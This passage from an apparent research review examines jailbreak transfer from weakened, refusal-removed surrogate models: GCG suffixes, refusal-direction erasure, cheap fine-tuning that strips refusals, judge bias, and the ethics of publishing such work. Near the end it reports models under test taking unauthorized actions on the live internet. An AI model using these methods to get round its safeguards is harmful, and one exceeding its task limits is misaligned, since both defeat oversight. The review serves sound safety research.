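The experiments gave similar results, even though real networks don't differ simply by random rotations. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting point. Attacks that changed the images transferred between classifiers, but attacks that changed the activations mostly did not, although those on the first layer sometimes transferred a little. The language-model attacks used lists of numbers that enter the model in place of words and need not match any real token. Their success on the original model varied a lot from run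 to run, so the evidence that they fail on independently trained models is weaker.

The proof doesn't explain why the suffixes in Meade and colleagues' study failed, because those were text. It guarantees transfer only between networks that give the same output for every input, and chat models differ in the behaviour that a jailbreak targets. Text attacks can transfer, but only if the two models respond to the text in similar ways. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also tested text suffixes developed on pairs of models that process both images and text. A single attack could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time on the other models. Transfer appeared stronger between models built on the same language model.

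### Models with a common parent

Attacks on a model's activations generally don't transfer to other models, and the main exception is transfer between closely related models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on three datasets and saved several checkpoints each time, giving 13 related models including the original. Attacks that bypassed real tokens transferred consistently between these models, often with the same success rate as on the model they were developed on.

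For any two of these related models, the average cosine between their activations for the same prompt was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently trained models. A second measure, which ignores rotation, was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. This is consistent with the proof, in which rotating the activations is enough to make an attack fail. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure also ignores rotation, so two models could score highly on it without being vulnerable to the same changes in activations.

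*One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether ordinary text attacks also transfer from a public model to private versions that companies might fine-tune from it. The eight public models were chat models that had already gone through safety training, although the paper calls them "pretrained". The researchers fine-tuned each one on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests.

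GCG suffixes worked better against a fine-tuned model when they were developed on its own parent than on unrelated parents. Suffixes from its own parent averaged 9% to 40% success, depending on the model family, compared with 30% to 70% when the researchers ran GCG on the fine-tuned model itself, which requires its weights. The researchers then designed an attack that favoured prompts likely to still work after fine-tuning, which raised average success to between 63% and 89%. Much of the gain came from this preference rather than a different search method. On models derived from Llama 2 7B, the new attack averaged 57% with the same kind of search as GCG, compared with 24% for GCG.

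Inheritance doesn't explain all of this success. The new attack often succeeded more than 60% of the time even when the surrogate was the parent of a model other than the target. Attacks developed on Qwen 7B worked better on a model derived from DeepSeek 7B than on one derived from Qwen. Still, a shared parent usually helped, and it seems to have helped suffixes from the checkpoint study transfer between two Llama models.

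Further safety training reduced the inherited weakness but did not remove it. When the researchers added reinforcement learning from human feedback after fine-tuning, the success rate fell by 5 to 13 points.

Differences in training probably explain why these results differ from those of the functional homotopy experiment, in which suffixes that jailbroke the original Llama models often failed on weakened copies. In *One Leak Away*, training on harmless data left the refusals almost intact, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their copies to comply with harmful requests, which probably changed more of what the suffixes exploited.

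The researchers also propose a defence for companies that fine-tune public models. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the parent's weights without changing its outputs. In tests on four families, this reduced the attack's average success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. The result is puzzling, because a change that leaves every output the same cannot by itself stop a text attack. Any protection must come from the later fine-tuning, which may change the altered weights differently from the originals. Companies would be unwise to rely on this defence until other researchers have reproduced the result.

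### The barrier before and after instruction tuning

A base model and its instruction-tuned version are close relatives, but they can differ enormously in how easily they produce harmful responses. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured this difference by making many random variations of each harmful request and collecting responses to them. For each request, the barrier *E* is defined by

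E = −log(average chance of success per attempt)

The typical barrier was 0.72 for the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a success rate of about 49% per attempt, and 4.40 for the instruction-tuned version, a rate of about 1.2%. An attacker would have an even chance of success after one attempt on the base model and about 56 on the instruction-tuned one.

Tuning also increased the differences between requests, raising the standard deviation of the barrier from 0.32 to 1.76. Requests one standard deviation either side of the average had success rates of 35% and 67% on the base model, but 0.2% and 7%, a 34-fold difference, on the tuned model. The base model therefore gives little indication of which requests will be hard to jailbreak after tuning.

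Biroli did not test whether attacks transferred between the two versions. The exact barriers should also be read with caution, because Biroli set the amount of random variation separately for each model and the results depend heavily on the judge. A human check of responses from a smaller Qwen model found that only 14% of those the main judge had flagged were harmful. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of safety training.

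### Choosing a weakened surrogate

None of these five studies developed attacks on a deliberately weakened model, so the last column of the table contains inferences from their results rather than tested recommendations.

| Factor | Evidence | Implication for a weakened surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The target's resistance | Large differences across 13 models, but causes unclear | Success on the surrogate is poor evidence of success on a well-defended target |
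| A shared parent | Repeated experiments on eight families | Start from the target's own parent if it is public |
| Push away from the refusal direction | Strong correlations, with small effects from interventions on one model | Leave enough of the refusal behaviour to measure the push |
| Aligned activations | A proof for a simple case, plus experiments | Essential mainly for attacks on activations, and easiest to preserve with light fine-tuning |
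| Similar representations | Correlations among 20 models and distillation of three pairs | Check that weakening has not made the surrogate less like the target |

These factors favour a lightly weakened model related to the target over a model that complies with everything. If the refusal direction were erased completely, a suffix optimised on the surrogate would have no refusal to suppress, and heavy fine-tuning could change the features that the surrogate shares with the target. But attacks are harder to find on a lightly weakened model, and researchers usually weaken models to make attacks easier to find.

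The best balance may lie in between, as it did for slightly robust image classifiers. To look for it, researchers could weaken one model in steps, develop the same number of attacks on each version and try them all on the same targets. The targets would need to include both related and unrelated models, and researchers would need to count how many attacks worked on each target as well as what share transferred.

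## What weakened models can and cannot show

Researchers can use a weakened model to find an attack, but what the attack proves depends on how they test it. They may claim from the same experiment that the original model has a vulnerability, that a real attacker could find it, or that a particular mechanism explains it. A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others, because each needs different evidence.

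### Existence, discovery and mechanism

To show that a vulnerability exists, researchers need an attack that works on the original model, no matter how they found it. If a suffix found using weakened copies makes the original give a harmful answer, the original has that vulnerability, even if the explanation for the method's success is wrong. One success is enough if the answer really is harmful, but estimating how often the attack works requires a proper sample.

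To show that a real attacker could find the vulnerability, someone has to carry out the attack with no more access, skill, time or money than a real attacker would have.

A claim about mechanism is harder to support, because a successful attack is not enough by itself. The claim requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause, holds other factors fixed and makes rival explanations less likely.

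| Study | Weakened or earlier version | Compared with | What they measured | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues; Lermen and colleagues; Volkov | Chat models fine-tuned to comply | The original models | Refusals or harmful answers, general ability | Fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss with refusals removed and skills added | o3 and other open-weight models | Biology and cybersecurity tests | Release would add little to the biological capabilities already available |
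| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after unlearning and then tampering | The same unlearned models under prompt attacks | Recovered knowledge of biology | Tampering gives a conservative estimate of what prompts could achieve |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat with selected weights removed | The intact models | Refusals, general ability | Refusals depend on a small, separable part of the model |
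| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models with one direction erased | The intact models, and models with the direction strengthened | Refusals | A single direction controls refusal |
| Jain and colleagues | Models before safety training | The same models after it | Where safe, unsafe and jailbroken inputs fall in the activations | Jailbreaks make unsafe inputs resemble safe ones |
| Wang and colleagues | A chain of progressively weakened copies | Searches on the original alone | Attack success on the original | Intermediate models make suffixes easier to find |
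| Yang and colleagues | Checkpoints from defensive training | Searches on the final model alone | Success of prompt injections | Standard tests had overstated the defences |
| Meade and colleagues | Base Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to refuse | Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling | Harmful answers after a suffix search | A model can learn to refuse without learning to resist attacks |
| Angell and colleagues | None: surrogates trained on the target's harmless answers | The same surrogates before that training | Transfer to the target | Jailbreaks exploit representations that models share |

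The studies by Wang's and Yang's teams are the best evidence that vulnerabilities exist, because both teams tested their finished suffixes on the model they wanted to assess. The fine-tuning studies show that the original models already held harmful knowledge, but they don't show that any prompt could extract it.

Qi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about real attackers, because they removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through a paid service open to ordinary customers. Volkov needed only published weights and a small budget, as did Lermen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues gave their auditor more access than an attacker would have, so the evidence that outsiders can break the same defences comes mainly from later attacks that used no checkpoints. Wang and colleagues' attack needs the model's weights, so outsiders can run it only on open-weight models.

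Arditi and colleagues make the strongest case for a mechanism, because erasing the direction and strengthening it had opposite effects. Jain and colleagues could control exactly what their models learned, but only in small models trained on an artificial language. Wang's and Yang's teams took measurements that fit their explanations, but only for attacks that succeeded. Angell and colleagues changed the supposed cause by making surrogates more like their targets, but the training may also have changed other things that affect transfer.

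### Damage that looks like danger

Weakening can change a model's abilities as well as its refusals, and a crude judge may not notice. Suppose that researchers put the same 100 harmful requests to a model and to a weakened copy, with these invented results:

| Response | Original | Weakened copy |
|---|---|---|
| Useful harmful answer | 10 | 10 |
| No refusal, but empty or garbled | 0 | 40 |
| Refusal | 90 | 50 |

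A judge that searches for refusal phrases gives the original model an attack success rate of 10% and the weakened copy 50%, while a judge that assesses the content gives both 10%. The weakening removed refusals on 40% of prompts without increasing the number of useful answers.

Damaging a model's abilities can also hide a vulnerability. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, so the model has to decipher it before it can comply. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that the less capable Haiku 4.5 could not. Similarly, a weakened copy that had lost some of its ability might resist an attack that works on the original, even though the copy is more willing to comply.

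### Judges that count empty compliance

One early study reported that translating requests into a little-used language got past GPT-4's safety training 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were empty or incoherent. They suspected that many published success rates had the same problem, and built a judge that takes the quality of the answer into account:

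score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague, unconvincing answer that scores 0.1 on both gets 0.1 overall, but a judge that checks only for refusals would give it 1.

Souly and colleagues compared the scores from this judge and seven others with five people's ratings of 1,361 responses. Many studies of weakened models have used judges of these kinds. In the table, bias is the average amount by which the judge's score exceeded the human one, and error is the average size of the difference in either direction, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

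| Judge | Similar judge used by | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Wei and colleagues; Lermen and colleagues | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness from 1 to 5 | Qi and colleagues | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| HarmBench classifier | Wang and colleagues | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT with a written rubric | Angell and colleagues | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The biases depend on the mix of responses, which included many failed jailbreaks, so they cannot simply be subtracted from earlier results. Qi and colleagues also counted only the top rating as harmful, which probably removed some of the inflation. Still, the first row is a good reason to distrust any comparison that rests on refusal phrases alone. Angell and colleagues saw the same problem in their own work, where weaker judges made transfer look more common than it was.

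Souly and colleagues then used a weakened model to find out why so many answers were poor. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral 8×7B that its developers trained not to refuse. Because Dolphin already complies with harmful requests, a jailbreak can hardly increase its compliance, and any change in its score should reflect the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions, so the effect was not limited to a weakened model.

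Newer evidence suggests that even careful judges do badly on the output of automated attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open-weight models, used a version of the StrongREJECT judge to pick out responses that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the text reverses the percentages. The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection in which half of the responses were harmful, and on average these judges did little better than guessing.

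Judges may still be useful on an ordinary mix of responses. Every response in the sample had already triggered one judge, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge can recognise. The human standard also differed, counting a response as harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A stricter standard based on usefulness would presumably have put the share of harmful responses below 22%.

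The length of the search helps explain how a judge with almost no average bias can be wrong about most of the responses it flags. One of the attacks made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose the model never complies and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts, the judge will flag about ten responses, and the chance that it flags none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If one flagged response counts as a success, the attack will appear to work on almost every request.

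The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. A reported rate of 90% with a precision of 30% becomes 27%. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction.

### Answers that lose quality under attack

Even a real answer may be worse than the model could have given without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on harmless subjects, because harmful answers are hard to grade. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers, and compared those answers with the known solutions. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

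tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only questions the model answered. If a model originally gets 80% right and a jailbroken version gets 60% of its answers right, the tax is 20/80, or 25%.

The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92% and had no clear relationship to how often the jailbreak succeeded. Fine-tuning the models to stop refusing largely preserved their accuracy. A weakened copy may therefore give much better answers than an attacker could get by prompting the original model.

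Two checks make the result more convincing. The models trained to refuse mathematics did about as well as before on questions about the humanities and social sciences, so the refusal training had probably not damaged them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to mention harmful things, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. Odd wording can itself cause mistakes, so they measured baseline accuracy on problems reworded to mention unicorns and other harmless things. Jailbreaks still reduced accuracy by up to 26% relative to this baseline.

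Stronger models may lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size among Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights. The figures are not directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues used mostly different attacks, took the best result from ten ways of asking each question and included questions the model did not answer.

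Zhu and colleagues' results come from one company's models and mostly from multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 fell by an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks, so jailbreaks may still reduce performance on harder tasks. The researchers still advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a strong model less capable. For such models, the gap between a weakened copy's answers and those of the jailbroken original may be small.

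### Reused requests, unequal searches and small samples

Wang and colleagues weakened a model with the same requests they used to test attacks, so the weakened copy may be a useful starting point only for those requests. An unequal search budget can also make one method appear better than another. If a method has a 5% chance of success in every 100 steps, it will succeed on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of requests after 1,000 steps and on 64% after 2,000. If its developers ran 2,000 steps but counted only 1,000, it would appear 24 points better than an identical method that ran for 1,000. The functional homotopy comparison was also flawed because it left some steps uncounted.

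Small samples are a problem even in a fair comparison. In the checkpoint study, one attack succeeded 18 times in 20, giving a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. This rules out a defence that usually works, but the defence could fail anywhere from about two-thirds of the time to almost every time. With 180 successes in 200, the interval would narrow to 85% to 94%.

Testing a model on more requests does not remove all chance variation, because training is partly random. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two collections of harmless instructions. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

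Every combination of model and data became substantially more harmful on average, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. The widest spread was among five versions of Llama with the same data and the same amount of training, which scored between 73% and 82%. If one of those versions had included a new safety measure, a researcher could have credited the measure with a nine-point improvement that came from the seed.

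Some of that range came from randomness in the responses rather than in the training. When Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model five times, its score generally varied more between tests than the original model's did. In one test, for example, a model criticised a user for requesting racist abuse, and in another the same model wrote the abuse. A higher sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, raised the average score of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral.

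These models were small, with at most 7 billion weights. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If Fraser and colleagues used the base versions, the rise in harmfulness is weaker evidence about losing safety training, but the variation between runs matters just as much. Because of that variation, testing one weakened copy on 1,000 requests gives a precise result for that copy but may give a poor estimate for another copy made the same way.

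### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims only that a vulnerability exists needs few controls. The researchers must try the attack on the original model, and a person must read its answer. Claims about how well a method works or why it works need more controls.

| Control | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Test on requests held out from the weakening | An advantage that exists only for the requests used in training |
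| Give every method the same budget and count failed attempts | An advantage that comes from more searching |
| Compare with a copy changed by an unrelated fine-tune | An effect of any further training mistaken for an effect of removing refusals |
| Test every copy's general ability | Damage mistaken for greater or lesser vulnerability |
| Apply the attack to harmless questions with known answers | A jailbreak that gets answers but makes them useless |
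| Use more than one judge and check a sample by hand | Empty compliance counted as success, or a result that depends on one judge |
| Repeat the weakening with different random seeds | A lucky or unlucky training run mistaken for a real difference |
| Try the finished attack on the original model | A weakness that exists only in the weakened copy |

The copy with an unrelated fine-tune would help most with questions about transfer. Suppose suffixes from an original model fail on a copy trained to comply with harmful requests. They could fail because the copy has lost its refusals, or because they were fitted so closely to the original model that any change to the weights might break them. If they also fail on a copy that had the same amount of harmless training, the loss of refusals is probably not the main reason.

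The harmless data needs careful selection, because fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also remove refusals. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the questions in their two collections, its harmfulness rose only slightly by the end of training, far less than with the answers that came with the collections. Training on a model's own answers is therefore a better option, since it uses the same procedure but leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. The result also suggests that new content or formatting, rather than the fine-tuning process itself, causes most of the damage to safety.

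Researchers comparing attacks on equal budgets can measure the budget in steps, computing time or queries. Steps are a fair measure only if each takes about the same time, and for an attack on a commercial service, the number of queries may matter more than computing time. Researchers can avoid choosing one unit by reporting success against each separately. They should also include the time spent making the weakened models in the total.

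Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because they can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were almost unanimous about some kinds of request but consistently disagreed with people. A hand-checked sample should therefore include responses on which all the judges agree, including those they marked as safe. Checking only flagged responses would reveal false successes but not harmful answers that every judge missed. The sample should also cover both the original and the weakened model, because a judge's error rate can differ between them.

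## The dispute over making and sharing weakened models

A weakened model is useful to researchers partly because it complies with harmful requests, which also makes it useful to people who want harmful answers. A research team can make a weakened model in private, publish its findings, publish the method or code, or release the model's weights. These carry different risks, so an argument for one may not justify another.

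Lermen and colleagues, who removed almost all refusals from Llama 2, considered two ways their work could cause harm. Someone might obtain their model and misuse it, or repeat the work and misuse the result. They kept the weights private to prevent direct misuse, and withheld the training data and exact method to make replication harder.

### Making a weakened model in private

The case for making a weakened model is strongest when a developer is about to release an open-weight model, because testing only the original could badly underestimate the risk. OpenAI was in this position when it ran its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

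Finding a weakness early also leaves more time to fix it. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, the study of training checkpoints, gives several reasons this matters. A fix can take a long time to develop, and many separate applications may need it. It may never reach open-weight models that other people have fine-tuned and deployed. Meanwhile, attackers can do damage quickly and may keep their discoveries secret.

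One objection is that someone might steal the weakened copy. Lermen and colleagues took standard security measures to prevent this. If the original model is open-weight, theft would add little danger, because the thief could make a similar copy for a few dollars. Theft of a closed model's weights would be much more serious, but a thief who stole the original could remove its refusals too. The danger that weakening adds comes mostly from people who can use the model without having its weights, such as employees with access to an internal chat service. A developer can reduce this danger by restricting access and logging prompts.

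### Publishing the findings

Before publishing, Qi and colleagues told OpenAI that fine-tuning could remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data had flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in the researchers' largest set, although a GPT-4 judge gave every one the highest harmfulness rating. OpenAI controlled the service, so it could add a better check. But the same judge flagged none of the ten examples written to teach obedience, so better screening would have solved only part of the problem. Screening also requires a company to inspect its customers' data, which may be private.

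A private warning to OpenAI would not have reached the businesses that fine-tune models, whose ordinary training data can also erode refusals.

Attackers learn from published findings too. If they read that a handful of examples is enough, they may decide an attack is worth trying, even if the paper leaves out the examples. Advance warning is also less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. But withholding the findings would not fix those copies either, and it would leave developers less prepared for their next release.

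### Publishing the method or the code

Other researchers can find mistakes in an experiment more easily if they have the code. SecAlign's developers had published the code for their prompt injection defence, which allowed Yang and colleagues to find the mismatch in prompt formats that had probably made the defence look more effective than it was. By contrast, nobody outside Lermen's team can repeat its experiment exactly, although later work has confirmed the general result.

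Sharing code also reduces the skill needed for misuse, because someone who could not turn a written description into a working program may still be able to run a finished one.

Defenders of publication can reply that most of the tools are already in general use. Volkov reports that removing refusals took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the speedup to better algorithms. Companies use most of these algorithms for ordinary fine-tuning, so suppressing papers about refusals would not have prevented most of the speedup. But one of the three methods Volkov tested, which needs no training, came directly from Arditi and colleagues' research on the refusal direction.

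The researchers have taken different precautions and given different justifications.

| Study | Precautions | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Told OpenAI before publication | OpenAI could use the results to improve its safeguards |
| Lermen and colleagues | Withheld the weights, training data and exact method; offered the test questions on request | Prevents direct misuse and makes replication harder |
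| Volkov | Named the methods but used private training data | None in the main text |
| Yang and colleagues | Described how to construct attacks, with little ready-made attack text | Only developers normally have the checkpoints |
| Angell and colleagues | Added recommendations for defenders | Safeguards depend on understanding how models fail |

Yang and colleagues say that their method carries a low risk of misuse because outsiders rarely have the checkpoints. But they also ran a version of the attack that approximated the checkpoints from a model's weights before and after the defensive training. Their claim therefore holds for closed models but not for open-weight models whose undefended versions are also public.

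Leaving ready-made attacks out of a paper also offers limited protection, because attackers can use a general procedure to produce new suffixes for later models. A paper that describes only the procedure may therefore help them for longer than one that prints only a few suffixes, which may stop working when the developer updates the model.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreak research can help attackers as well as defenders, and argue that nobody can build robust safeguards without understanding how models fail. This is a good reason to do the research, but it would apply to almost any jailbreak paper, so it is little help in deciding which details to leave out.

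Qi and colleagues printed one of their small training sets in full. Nothing in it was harmful in itself, which shows why a rule against publishing harmful text would be inadequate. The risk from a training set depends on its effect on a model as well as on what it says.

### Releasing the weights

Releasing weakened weights is the hardest to justify because nobody can undo it. A weakened copy is also easy to share. According to Volkov, an add-on under 100 megabytes can remove the refusals from an ordinary copy of Llama 3, so a user would not need to know how to train a model.

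The best scientific argument for releasing weakened models is that two copies weakened in the same way may behave differently, as Fraser and colleagues' repeated runs suggest. If a team publishes a surprising result but keeps its copy private, others may be unable to tell whether the result was a mistake or a quirk of that copy. Researchers can also use released models for new purposes, as Souly and colleagues did with Dolphin in their study of answer quality.

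Researchers can get many of these benefits by sharing the weights privately. Arditi and colleagues gave Volkov the weights of their edited model, which he tested on standard benchmarks. But private sharing favours people who already know each other. A university or research institute could instead hold the weights and let approved researchers run experiments on them.

Removing refusals from a public model takes few resources, which weakens the arguments on both sides. A skilled attacker gains very little from the release of a weakened copy, but most researchers can also make their own. Release helps researchers most when they need one particular copy, and the danger is greatest when it reaches people who could not have made one.

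### When publication adds little risk

Many arguments about release depend on marginal risk, which is the harm that an act adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with publication − expected harm without it

The claim that publication adds little risk is strongest when something equally useful is already public. Volkov reports that someone released a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with its refusals removed 20 days after the original came out. Anyone who wanted such a model could then download it, so another of similar quality would have made little difference. This single example does not show how quickly the same would happen to other models.

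Releasing a weakened model's weights can add risk even when the method for making it is already public. The marginal risk depends on how many people would misuse the model but cannot yet make or obtain it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people would misuse a certain model if they had it, but only 500 of them could follow the published method. Releasing the weights raises the number able to misuse it from 500 to 10,000. If an equally good copy is already available, the release does not increase that number.

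The claim also becomes weaker when an old method works on a newer, more capable model. Lermen and colleagues thought people could do only limited harm with the models of their time, but expected future models to be much more dangerous. Removing refusals from such a model could create a serious new risk even if the method had been widely known for years. A decision to publish weakened Llama 2 weights would therefore be a poor precedent for later models.

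Timing matters more for a closed service, because attackers can use a newly published weakness until the company fixes it. Publishing after the fix adds little risk, which is the main argument for telling the company first and agreeing on a publication date. If the company cannot or will not fix the weakness, a delay protects users only until someone else finds it.

Small additions can also add up. One paper may halve the cost of removing refusals, another may reduce the damage to general ability, and a third may provide convenient code. Each team can truthfully say its own paper changed little, even though the papers together have made misuse much easier. If teams publish because they expect others to, they can also make that expectation come true.

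*One Leak Away* found that releasing a model's weights can also make private models fine-tuned from them easier to attack. A weakened copy adds little to this risk if the original is already public. But if a company kept the original private and released only a weakened version, it would give attackers a model closely related to its commercial product to develop attacks on.

### Does a defender gain by disclosing its defences?

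Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much a defender loses by being open. They studied image classifiers and considered openness about only one thing, whether the defender had trained the classifier to resist attacks. In their game, the defender chooses between an ordinary and a defended classifier, and the attacker chooses between an ordinary and a defended surrogate. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that the defender's classifier mislabels under one type of attack. The attacker tries to raise this percentage, and the defender tries to lower it.

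| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces that it uses a defended classifier, the attacker will choose a defended surrogate, and the error rate will be 36.41%. A defender that keeps its choice secret can do slightly better by using the ordinary classifier some of the time. Let q be the probability that it does so. The best value of q makes both surrogates equally useful to the attacker:

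58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The solution is q ≈ 0.215, which gives an error rate of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker chooses. Secrecy therefore lowers the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this calculation for nine attacks on two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Disclosure left the defender worse off by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure left the defender worse off by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

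These losses are small compared with the benefit of the defence. Against an attacker who knows which classifier the defender uses, the defended classifier in the table has an error rate almost 22 points lower than the ordinary one. The defender's exact loss from disclosure also depends on which defended surrogate is used in the calculation. Fenaux and colleagues used one of median robustness for the game. With the least and most robust of the three they tested on ImageNet, the same calculation gives 0.53 and 0.41 points respectively.

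The defender also cannot gain from disclosure under the rules of the game, because only the error rate counts and telling the attacker more can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The game leaves out outside researchers who report flaws, customers who choose safer products and other developers who copy good defences. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate one harm of openness, but not to determine whether the benefits are larger.

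Disclosure raises the error rate only because a defender that discloses its choice has to commit to one type of classifier. If it could instead announce that it would pick the ordinary classifier at random 21.5% of the time, the attacker would know the policy but not the choice made on each occasion. The error rate would stay at 36.07%, the same as if the policy were secret. In Kerckhoffs's terms, only the choice on each occasion has to stay secret, like the key to a cipher.

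The result has little bearing on publishing research on weakened chat models. Anyone can find out that a chat model refuses harmful requests by sending it one, so its developer could not keep that secret. A method for removing refusals gives an attacker much more than this yes-or-no fact, and the study did not try to measure the effect of sharing such a method.

For their experiments, Fenaux and colleagues depended on public attack code and defended classifiers that other teams had released. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated attacks on defended classifiers by using only ordinary surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from a defended surrogate raised the error rate of defended targets by 17.2 points, compared with 4.6 points for the best attack from an ordinary surrogate.

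### Access for outside researchers

Developers can let independent evaluators test a model without refusals or filters while keeping its weights private. The evaluators can then measure dangerous capabilities without the public getting a weakened copy. But the developer usually decides who gets access, how long they have it, and what they may publish. Evaluators who depend on the company for future access may also hesitate to criticise it. Researchers without this access mostly have to work on open-weight models, which may differ from the commercial systems they are concerned about.

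Independent tests of a commercial service can also conflict with its terms of use. Qi and colleagues' 330 test requests, for example, covered uses that the companies' policies prohibit. A researcher who sends such requests without permission could lose access to the service. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers followed rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.

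An attacker can claim to be a researcher. A company could ask people to register their tests in advance, but then it would know when to expect them and might treat the testers' accounts differently. It could instead judge testers afterwards by whether they reported the problem promptly, took no more data than they needed and avoided harming users. This would protect unannounced tests, but researchers would be less certain beforehand that their own tests would be protected.

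Open-weight models raise a different legal question because the person who modifies one may have no continuing relationship with its developer. A licence can prohibit certain uses, but the developer may never learn what someone does with a private copy. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

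Removing refusals takes far less computing power than that threshold. Volkov did it to Llama 3 70B in less than an hour, while training a model of that size from scratch takes far more computing power. The computing power used for a modification may be a reasonable guide to how much new ability it adds, but not to how much of the original safety training remains. A rule aimed at weakened models would need to consider how the model's behaviour changed and allow for the possibility that harmless fine-tuning removed refusals by accident.

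### Containing models during tests

A model that only writes text can do little harm during an experiment if the researchers keep its weights and answers private. AI agents are riskier because they can browse the web, run programs or send messages, so a mistake in the test can affect people outside it.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models it was testing with their filters off had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Turning off filters leaves a model's weights unchanged, so these were not weakened models. The incidents are therefore evidence that testers cannot rely on training alone to keep a model within the limits of a test.

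They are not evidence that removing refusals makes such actions more likely. Refusing a harmful request is different from staying within the limits of an assigned task, and fine-tuning could weaken one without affecting the other. To test this, researchers would have to give the original and weakened versions the same tasks and tools, with the filters off for both, and count how often each exceeded its instructions.

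Until someone has done this, it would be unwise to assume that a weakened agent is as easy to contain as the original. The limits should be outside the model, because the researchers have removed some of its restraints. They can run the agent on an isolated network with simulated websites, give it accounts that cannot affect real systems, and use a separate program to stop it if it tries to connect elsewhere.

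Strict isolation can also make a test less informative. Web browsing accounted for part of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology results, so a test without it would have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. A saved copy of selected websites would be safer than the live internet, but the agent might fail because the copy lacked a page it needed. Researchers can check which pages the agent tried to open and add suitable ones before repeating the test.
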